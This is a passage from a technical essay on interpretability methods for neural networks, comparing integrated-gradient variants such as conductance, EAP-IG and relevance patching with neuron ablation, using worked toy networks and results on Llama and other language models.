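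For example, let a layer have two neurons, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, and let the output be $a - b$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Neuron $a$ rises by 2, and the output's gradient with respect to $a$ is 1, so its conductance is 2. Neuron $b$ rises by 1, and the output's gradient with respect to $b$ is −1, so its conductance is −1. The two conductances add up to 1, which is the change in the output.

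The assumption about routes fails for the neurons of a transformer, because the residual stream carries information past every MLP. The conductances of one MLP's neurons add up only to the part of the change in the output that passes through that MLP. Adding the conductances from several layers doesn't fix this, because a signal that passes through a neuron in layer 5 and then one in layer 20 counts twice. Conductance can still rank the neurons, but the scores of the top 50 from many layers overlap and may add up to more than the whole change.

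Conductance is also linear, and it is zero for a neuron that has no effect on the output or does not respond to the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend it as the mathematically natural extension of IG, but they do not prove that it is the only method with these properties.

### A saturated neuron

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the advantage over simpler scores with a tiny network that doubles its input, $y = 2x$, and caps the result, $z = \min(y, 1)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ goes from 0 to 2 and $z$ from 0 to 1. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is 1 until $x$ reaches 0.5, and 0 after that, so the conductance of $y$ is

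$$(1 - 0)\left[\int_0^{0.5} 1 \cdot 2\, d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0 \cdot 2\, d\alpha\right] = 1$$

This matches the change in output, as it should, because $y$ is the only neuron. A common shortcut, gradient times activation, looks only at the end of the path. There the activation is 2 and the gradient 0, so the score is 0. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes an output stuck at 1. With "max" the output would be 2 and the shortcut would score 2.)

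The shortcut can also overestimate a neuron's effect. If $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$ and $y = x$, an input of 1.1 raises the output by only 0.1. Conductance is also 0.1, but the shortcut, gradient times activation, gives 1 × 1.1 = 1.1. The published version of this example sets the input just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the shortcut correctly gives 0.

Internal influence, another method from the same year, averages the gradient along the path but doesn't multiply by the change in the neuron, so it can get the sign wrong. If $y = -x$ and the output is $y$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance of $y$ is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

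### A sum that computers can handle

Computing conductance directly from its definition takes a lot of computation, because it needs the derivative of each neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images because their program scaled so badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the sum over inputs by applying the chain rule a second time.

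On the straight line, each input feature moves at a constant rate, $dx_i/d\alpha = x_i - x_i'$. Putting this rate inside the integral gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j} \left( \sum_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha} \right) d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The bracket is just the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the way. What remains is the general formula for a path method, with the layer's activations in place of the input features. The path is the curve that the activations trace while the input moves in a straight line. Shrikumar and colleagues call the result Neuron Integrated Gradients, and their code computes it as a sum over $n$ steps:

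$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y_j} \left( y_j(x^{(k)}) - y_j(x^{(k-1)}) \right), \qquad x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')$$

At each point, a forward pass gives all the activations and a backward pass gives all the gradients. For each neuron, the program multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous point, then adds up the products over all the points.

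An example with a curved path also helps distinguish the later variants. Let one input $x$ go from 0 to 1, and let the layer contain $a = x$ and $b = x^2$, so that the output $F = ab$ also rises from 0 to 1. The gradient of $F$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so the conductance of $a$ is $\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = 1/3$. The conductance of $b$ is $\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x\,dx = 2/3$. Approximating the integrals with ten steps gives 0.385 and 0.715, which total 1.1. With a hundred steps, the total is 1.01.

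Shrikumar and colleagues note that their method inherits Implementation Invariance from IG, but inside a network this invariance is limited. The score depends on which neurons the layer contains, though not on how the network computes the layer from the input or the output from the layer. Two networks can compute the same function with entirely different hidden neurons, and then there are no matching neurons to compare.

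### What moves along the path

Most recent work on language models uses methods related to conductance rather than conductance itself. Arora and colleagues distinguish these methods in an appendix. They differ mainly in what they move from its baseline to its actual value.

EAP-IG, introduced by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov in 2024, moves the input between two prompts, such as the Sweden prompt and the France prompt. It works as follows:

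1. Run the model on both prompts and record how much the output of every component differs between them.
2. Blend the two prompts' embeddings in several proportions, token by token.
3. Run the model on each blend and backpropagate from the metric to get the gradient at every component.
4. Average the gradients, and multiply the average by the difference from the first step.

To score a neuron, the method multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the average gradient with respect to that activation. To score an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it uses the change in $u$'s output and the average gradient with respect to $v$'s input. A single set of passes therefore scores every component and every edge.

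The node version of EAP-IG, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, is close to conductance. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation at that step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. The two agree if the activation changes at a steady rate. If it stays constant for most of the path and then jumps, EAP-IG gives the gradients from the constant stretch the same weight as those from the jump. Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified integral and consider conductance arguably the most principled version, although recent benchmarks leave it out.

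IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues, keeps the input fixed and gradually changes one neuron's activation from its value on the contrasting prompt to its value on the actual one, recomputing everything downstream and averaging the gradient. If only one neuron changes, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes the score exactly equal to the change in the metric when that activation is replaced. A single forward pass measures the same thing, so integrating would be unnecessary. Arora and colleagues report ten backward passes for IG, so their program must change many neurons' activations together.

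On the $F = ab$ network, the variants give these scores:

| Method | What moves | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input, with neurons following | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG | The input, with neurons following | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | One neuron, the rest fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, whole layer | All neurons in the layer, in a straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

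All four satisfy Linearity and give zero to a neuron that the output does not depend on. Only conductance and the whole-layer version keep completeness. Conductance and EAP-IG break Symmetry-Preservation at the level of neurons. Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the output unchanged, and both go from 0 to 1, but they receive unequal scores because $b$ is smaller than $a$ along the path.

The whole-layer version treats the layer as if it were the input, so it satisfies IG's axioms. However, its straight-line path passes through $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.5$, a combination that no value of $x$ produces. Conductance uses only combinations that the network computes from some input, even if that input is a blend of two prompts that can't be written as text.

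### Neurons compared with autoencoder features

Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford used IG-activations to test the widespread belief that circuits made of neurons have to be large. Because of that belief, much recent work replaces neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Each layer needs its own SAE, and the SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly, which leaves an error that the circuit's features don't explain.

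Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences came from four templates, some with another noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the correct next verb is "have". For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences for scoring and 40 others for evaluation. They silenced nodes by setting them to their average activations. If a circuit is perfect, silencing everything else preserves the whole logit difference, and silencing the circuit itself removes it entirely.

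Using activations from before the MLP's second matrix closed most of the gap to SAE features, though with IG scores neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits. The earlier figure of about 200 neurons comes from a different scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which gave nearly perfect results on both measures and matched the SAE features. The abstract rounds the figure to about 100. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so there could be fewer distinct neurons.

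The comparison seems fair to the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node whenever its score was high enough. The pattern held on two Gemma 2 models from Google, and making the SAEs four times wider on the smaller one changed little. It also held when Arora and colleagues dropped the contrasting sentences and scored neurons against a baseline of zero, which matters because many behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt.

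The distribution of the IG scores may explain why the choice of activations mattered so much. Scores for activations before the second matrix were more extreme, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total. They were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas scores for the MLP outputs clustered in the last two. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries, neurons at the subject and the following preposition were mostly in middle layers and encoded whether the subject was plural. Neurons at the last word before the verb were mostly in very late layers and encoded the form of the verb.

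### Relevance patching

RelP replaces IG's path with a simplified backward pass. The model runs normally on the prompt. When computing gradients, the program then treats the attention weights, the factor that rescales the stream, and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants, fixed at their values from that run. This makes the network much closer to linear, so one backward pass is enough. A neuron's score is the change in its activation times the gradient in this simplified network.

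Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. At $z = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The true gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant 0.88, so the slope is 0.88 and the score is 1.76, the same as IG with a baseline of zero.

Each Llama neuron then multiplies the SiLU result by a second quantity computed from the same input, and ordinary gradients count this product twice. If the two factors are $2x$ and $3x$, the product at $x = 1$ is 6, but its gradient is 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so the score is 6, the same as the product. Arora and colleagues use this rule to prove completeness for a baseline of zero.

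The proof doesn't extend to comparisons with a contrasting prompt, and the 200-neuron result used one. For example, if $z$ goes from 1 to 2, SiLU's output rises by 1.03, but the frozen slope gives a rise of only 0.88. RelP also lacks Implementation Invariance, because its rules apply to particular operations and so depend on how the programmer writes the network. LRP, from which RelP takes the halving rule, has the same weakness.

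RelP still beat IG in almost every comparison on subject–verb agreement, and it was also better at choosing connections. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, pruned the edges between them, and kept over 80% of the metric with about 100,000 edges. They got the best results by blocking gradients through the MLPs in between, so that each edge measured only one neuron's direct effect on another.

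RelP's advantage is smaller for large components. One benchmark scores edges between attention heads and whole MLPs in Llama 3.1, and lower numbers mean that circuits of all sizes stay closer to the full model. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, as did plain edge attribution patching, which uses one ordinary gradient and no path. EAP-IG averaged 0.10 and a random choice 0.74. Arora and colleagues count RelP as best on three tasks, but two of those are ties. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to prefer RelP to plain edge attribution patching for heads and MLPs, and the case for RelP depends on the results for individual neurons.

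In a case study, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP attributed at least 0.5% of the metric to each of 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, chose 23, and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but the six groups leave out the other 234 neurons.

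### Whether a neuron is a sensible unit

IG can score a neuron even if no one can describe what it does. But if a neuron responds to several concepts, silencing it to change one behaviour may damage others, and its score on one task is weak evidence of its role in other tasks. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the natural units of a network's computation but not of human understanding. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

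In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The interpretability company Goodfire, where Cammarata works, had examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing arises because neurons gradually come to detect more things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one knows the history.

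Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of a newer Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some do mix concepts. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with random text as the comparison.

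*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separates what makes a neuron fire from what it adds to the residual stream. One Llama neuron fires on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

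This is more reassuring for attribution than for silencing, because an IG score measures what a neuron contributes on a particular prompt, and a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still add different concepts on different prompts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

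A circuit can be large even when its neurons are easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in each forward pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error on 23 open models and counted the neurons that had to stay. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

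These counts are far larger than Arora and colleagues' 200 because predicting arbitrary text draws on everything the model has learned, whereas their agreement test measures only which neurons make "are" more likely than "is". The test also holds neurons outside the circuit at their average activation instead of zero, so the circuit doesn't have to supply what all the sentences have in common.

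## Why a high attribution does not show that a neuron is needed

Critics of gradient scores sometimes say that attribution measures only correlation. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, for example, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues call earlier attribution methods "correlation-based measures" and recommend intervening on a network's connections instead. They compare their own method with several of the earlier ones, including IG.

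The saying is true in general if it means that we can't infer the effect of removing a neuron from a score added up along a path. An example with two neurons is enough to prove this. The saying is sometimes true if it means that neurons with a high average score over a dataset may merely accompany the behaviour. It is false if it means that IG measures a statistical association between a neuron and the output.

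### IG differentiates the network itself

A correlation describes how two quantities vary together across examples. IG instead uses the derivatives of the function the network computes, so it can distinguish neurons that no correlation could separate.

Suppose a network has one input $x$, two hidden neurons $h_1 = h_2 = x$, and output $F = h_1$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, both neurons correlate perfectly with the output. IG gives $h_1$ a score of 1 and $h_2$ a score of 0, because the gradient with respect to $h_2$ is 0 along the whole path. If we rewire the network so that $F = h_2$, the scores swap, but every activation and output stays the same for every $x$, so we can't detect the rewiring from statistics on activations and outputs.

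Some attribution methods measure association. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) examines Shapley values, which average over feature orders. One version draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. In the paper's example, $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the input (1, 1), this version gives each feature 1/4, although $x_2$ does not affect $f$. If the missing feature is instead drawn independently of the known one, the scores are 1/2 and 0. Janzing and colleagues prefer this second version because a program's inputs cause its output, however the things those inputs describe affect one another.

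*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular attribution methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus some noise, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$ to recover the signal. With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the inputs are 5 and 3 and the output is 2. IG with a baseline of zero attributes 5 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets a substantial score even though it is unrelated to the signal. This is a defect if we want to learn which inputs are associated with the signal, but it is correct if we want to learn which inputs the model uses, since setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output from 2 to 5.

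IG scores are specific to one trained network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. The proof relies on there being equally good models in which different features matter. The networks $F = h_1$ and $F = h_2$ are such a pair, so a ranking that is right for one is wrong for the other.

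### Neurons that accompany the behaviour

Researchers usually rank neurons by their average score over many prompts, so the choice of prompts can give a high rank to neurons that have little to do with the behaviour in general. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, found a likely case in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Mueller traced which autoencoder features feed into a feature that helps the model continue a sequence such as "1, 2, 3". The circuit contained the expected detectors for numbers, lists and increasing sequences, but also features that fire inside citations of the form "[@12]".

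Many of the texts Mueller used contained such citations. The citation features did influence the succession feature on those texts, so their scores weren't wrong, but the scores may reflect the dataset's format rather than how the model counts. Mueller recommends more varied prompts and a separate evaluation set that differs from the first in controlled ways.

Averaging can also hide neurons. A neuron that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages 0, even though it matters on every prompt. Apollo Research ran into this kind of cancellation when trying to extend IG from single examples to datasets, and decided to combine the squares of the scores instead. Squaring prevents the cancellation, but it loses the sign of the neuron's effect, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

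One reader of Apollo Research's post suggested that single examples might be more informative than datasets. The reply was that on a single example, the direction that mattered in a layer is trivially the direction of the activation vector. It takes many examples to show which directions the network reuses.

### Four networks with two neurons

Even a score from a single, well-chosen prompt does not show that the network needs the neuron. Keep $h_1 = h_2 = x$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1, and compare two outputs:

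$$F_{\text{OR}} = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2), \qquad F_{\text{AND}} = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

Both networks output 0 at the start and 1 at the end. When each neuron is 0 or 1, the OR network outputs 1 if at least one neuron is 1, and the AND network outputs 1 only if both are.

In the OR network, the output rises until $x = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. The gradient with respect to each neuron is therefore 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each neuron scores 0.5. In the AND network, the gradient is 0 over the first half and 1 over the second, and each neuron again scores 0.5.

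If we now set $h_1$ to 0 at the end of the path and leave $h_2$ at 1, the OR network still outputs $\min(1, 1) = 1$, but the AND network's output falls from 1 to $\max(0, 0) = 0$. Only the AND network needs the neuron, even though the scores, activations and original outputs were the same in both networks.

A fourth network shows that a neuron can be needed even when its score is zero. Let $F = h_1 h_2$, with $h_1 = x$ as before but $h_2$ fixed at 1. Because $h_2$ never changes, its score is 0, and $h_1$ gets a score of 1. But setting $h_2$ to 0 reduces the output to 0.

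| Network | Scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Cost of zeroing $h_1$ | Cost of zeroing $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bystander: $h_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate: $h_1 h_2$, with $h_2 = 1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bystander and the gate also have identical scores, but the network needs $h_2$ only in the gate example. A language model could plausibly contain a gate, such as a neuron that fires whenever the prompt asks for a capital and lets other neurons supply the country. This neuron would be equally active on the France and Sweden prompts, so a score that compares the two prompts would be 0, but zeroing the neuron might ruin both answers.

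The OR network is a version of an old puzzle about causes, which Mueller retells. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where several causes more often add up, so that each has a measurable effect. Researchers had found a related case, in which a backup component takes over only after they silence the main one.

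Sarpong and Commey point out that removing one feature measures only what it contributes when all the others are present. The drop in output from silencing one neuron is therefore not the true importance that IG fails to measure. The drops for the two neurons add up to 0 in the OR network and 2 in the AND network, although the output changed by 1 from its baseline in both.

### When the score and the ablation effect agree

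Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the effect of removing one input feature as an integral of gradients, which makes it easy to compare with IG. For a neuron with activation $h_j$, replaced by 0, the effect is

$$F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_j = 0) = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\big(h_1, \dots, \alpha h_j, \dots, h_n\big)\, d\alpha$$

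Silencing $h_j$ changes only that neuron and leaves the others at their actual values, whereas IG moves all the neurons together. On a square with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as its axes, IG follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), while silencing $h_1$ compares the two ends of the side from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Along this side, the OR network's output stays constant and the AND network's output rises, but IG's total along the diagonal is the same for both networks.

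The two calculations must agree if the gradient for each neuron doesn't depend on the other neurons. This happens when the output is additive in the layer's activations:

$$F(h) = c + f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2) + \cdots + f_n(h_n)$$

The gradient with respect to $h_j$ is then just the slope of $f_j$. If $h_j$ goes from a baseline of $h_j'$ to its actual value, adding up this slope along the way gives

$$\mathrm{score}_j = f_j(h_j) - f_j(h_j')$$

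Replacing the neuron's activation with some value $a_j$ lowers the output by

$$\mathrm{effect}_j = f_j(h_j) - f_j(a_j)$$

The two are equal if $a_j = h_j'$. So the score must match the ablation effect if the output is additive and the researcher replaces the activation with its baseline value. The same holds for groups, because the effect of silencing several neurons is then the sum of their separate effects. (EAP-IG also needs each activation to change at a steady rate, or each $f_j$ to be a straight line.)

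The choice of replacement value matters even in the simplest networks. Let $F = 2h$, with an activation of 3 on the France prompt and 1 on the Sweden prompt. The score relative to the Sweden prompt is 4. Replacing the France activation with 1 also lowers the output by 4, but replacing it with 0 lowers the output by 6, and replacing it with a dataset average of 1.5 lowers it by 3. The same mismatch occurs in the gate network, where $h_2$ has a baseline of 1. Replacing $h_2$ with 1 leaves the output unchanged, which matches its score, but replacing it with 0 reduces the output to 0.

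Additivity is also necessary if we want agreement for every input. Suppose the score of each of two neurons always equals the effect of returning it to its baseline. By completeness, the two effects must add up to the whole change in the output:

$$F(h_1, h_2) - F(h_1', h_2') = \big[F(h_1, h_2) - F(h_1', h_2)\big] + \big[F(h_1, h_2) - F(h_1, h_2')\big]$$

Rearranging gives

$$F(h_1, h_2) = F(h_1', h_2) + F(h_1, h_2') - F(h_1', h_2')$$

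With the baseline fixed, the right-hand side is a function of $h_2$ plus a function of $h_1$ minus a constant, so $F$ is additive. The argument extends to larger layers. In a network with interactions, the two numbers can still be equal on a particular input, but they don't have to be.

Ancona and colleagues prove a related result about when the scores in every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group. IG, gradient times input and three other methods all meet this condition only if the model behaves linearly. Linearity is a stricter requirement than additivity, and it is needed here because gradient times input requires each feature's effect to be linear. For example, if $F = h_1^2 + h_2^2$ and the baseline is zero, IG and ablation both give $h_1$ a score of $h_1^2$, but gradient times input gives it $2h_1^2$.

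In a transformer, the neurons of the last MLP come closest to meeting the condition, because their effects on the logit difference are nearly additive. Neurons in earlier layers feed into attention heads and other neurons, where their effects can interact.

IG's scores for individual neurons may not match the effects of ablating them one at a time. However, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) derives from completeness that the scores of a layer add up exactly to the effect of replacing the entire layer with its baseline activations. In both the OR and the AND network, the scores add up to 1, and silencing both neurons lowers the output by 1.

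For the same reason, IG can be the better guide when removing many parts at once. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one by one from an image of a handwritten zero, following either IG's ranking or a ranking based on removing each pixel alone. The output changed faster at first under the single-pixel ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more under IG's. They suggest that removing a single pixel from the middle of the image hardly mattered while its neighbours remained, but that removing several together did.

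### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also proves a general limit on what IG scores can reveal. It considers a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower the predicted chance of default.

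The user must decide which of two behaviours, such as "increasing" and "decreasing", the model shows within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's actual value. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of answering "decreasing". Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that are increasing near the input, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models that are decreasing there. The theorem applies to any attribution method, including IG, that is complete and is linear in a narrower sense than the Linearity axiom. In this sense, a method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model.

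There are two assumptions as well. The baseline must have some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to follow either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and be piecewise linear outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these conditions, every test satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

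A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer gets 1 on one and 0 on the other. So no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently near the input. Take one feature with a value of 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. The first model's output rises in a straight line from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.8 at the lower edge of the neighbourhood, then continues with slope 1. The second model's output rises from 0.5 to 1.2 at the same edge, then falls with slope −1. Both models output 1 at the input, so completeness gives both a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though the first is increasing there and the second is decreasing. We can give the score any value by changing the output at the baseline, and linearity lets us add other features without affecting it.

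In this example, the score correctly predicts the effect of silencing the feature by setting it to its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues build all their counterexamples from additive models, in which IG and ablation to the baseline must agree. But their theorem applies if the replacement value is closer to the actual activation than the baseline is, as an average activation might be. A researcher who scores neurons against zero and then replaces them with their averages therefore has no general guarantee that the scores will predict the effect.

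The OR and AND networks cover the case that the theorem leaves open. The IG scores are 0.5 and 0.5 in both networks, so any rule that uses only these scores has the same probability $p$ of declaring that the network needs $h_1$ in each case. The rule is therefore right about the AND network with probability $p$ and about the OR network with probability $1 - p$. This means the inequality also holds for ablation to the baseline when neurons can interact.

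These are worst-case results, and IG could do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to show that IG also fails on average. They considered models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, and concluded that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time. But their proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, and the stated result omits this assumption. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.9, the signs disagree in only about 1% of models. No single baseline meets both the zero-average assumption and the stated conditions, so the result covers only versions of IG that average over several baselines.

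Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could identify whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Both tests involved changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which favours methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of removing a neuron entirely.

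Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the model directly. For ten features of a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases of sensitivity with no false alarms. Silencing a neuron and measuring the metric is the same kind of direct test.

### The debate over Apollo Research's defence

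Apollo Research wanted IG for a different purpose: finding modules in networks, meaning groups of features that interact strongly with one another. To do this, it needed to measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next, but the measure didn't have to describe what the interaction computes. Apollo Research argued that IG satisfies a list of sensible axioms and handles simple cases where cruder scores fail.

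In the comments, one reader was sceptical, saying that we have no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The OR network illustrates this concern, because each neuron's entire score comes from values of $x$ below 0.5, where the activations differ from those on the actual input. A score based only on the gradient at the actual input, which is 0, correctly predicts that silencing either neuron alone doesn't change the output. But someone using that score to choose which neurons to silence would miss both, although together they produce the whole output.

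The same reader's objection to completeness has more force when the aim is to predict ablations. Completeness prevents IG from matching single ablations, because IG's scores must add up to the actual change in output. That change is 1 in both the OR and AND networks, but the effects of the single ablations add up to 0 in the OR network and 2 in the AND network. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly argue that requiring scores to add up to a meaningful total generally doesn't help answer questions about what the model would do if something changed. Wanting a bounded share of the output is reasonable for Apollo Research's purpose, but not for deciding whether a network needs a neuron.

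Another reader asked whether IG was just slower than ablating to a baseline. Someone replied that IG is slower for a single interaction but faster for all the connections between two layers. With 4,096 features per layer and ten steps, measuring how each connection affects the final loss takes 4,096², or about 17 million, forward passes with ablation, compared with 40,960 forward and backward passes with IG. This advantage depends on measuring the final loss. Apollo Research's formula instead scores each feature's effect on the next layer's features. Ablation can measure that in 4,096 forward passes, because we can silence one feature and read off all the changes in the next layer at once.

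## Silencing neurons and what counts as necessity

Ablation directly tests a neuron's effect on a behaviour, which attribution only estimates. But the network can't run without a value for that neuron, so the researcher has to replace its activation with another number, and the damage to the behaviour depends on the number chosen.

### Ablation as an intervention

Judea Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Suppose a neuron's activation $h$ is 0 on half of a set of prompts, and the model does badly on exactly those prompts. The zero activation may cause the errors, or those prompts may be about obscure countries that the model would get wrong anyway. We can separate the two explanations by setting the activation to 0 on every prompt while keeping the prompts the same. Pearl writes this operation as $\mathrm{do}(h = 0)$.

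McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain how to apply the theory to a network. The prompt supplies the outside conditions, and each activation is a function of the prompt and of earlier activations. The intervention $\mathrm{do}(h = a)$ swaps the neuron's own function for the constant $a$. Everything upstream stays as it was, and everything downstream recomputes. For a metric $F$ and a prompt $x$, the effect of silencing a set of neurons $S$ is

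$$\mathrm{effect}_S(x) = F(x) - F\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_S = a_S)\big)$$

In practice this takes four steps:

1. Choose the neurons to silence, and the token positions at which to silence them.
2. Choose a replacement value for each one.
3. Run the model on the test prompts, overwriting each chosen activation when the computation reaches it.
4. Compute the metric and compare it with the metric from an ordinary run.

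Most causal researchers have an uncertain model of their subject and few chances to intervene. With a neural network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every function exactly and can intervene as often as they like. The effect of silencing a neuron on a given prompt is therefore easy to measure, but much harder to interpret.

### Choosing a replacement value

| Ablation | Replacement value | Does the behaviour survive if... |
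|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the neuron adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | the neuron keeps its usual level but stops varying? |
| Resample | Its value on a random other prompt | the neuron carries information about an unrelated prompt? |
| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen contrasting prompt | the neuron carries the contrasting prompt's information? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | the neuron can't respond to the prompt, but has the best possible fixed value? |

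Some researchers use "activation patching" for any replacement with a value from another run, including resampling. Patching also works in reverse, as a test of sufficiency. Copying a neuron's activation from the France prompt into a run on the Sweden prompt tests whether that neuron can restore the answer "Paris".

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method in the table. If $M(x)$ is the model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between two outputs, the optimal constant is

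$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = a)),\, M(x)\big)$$

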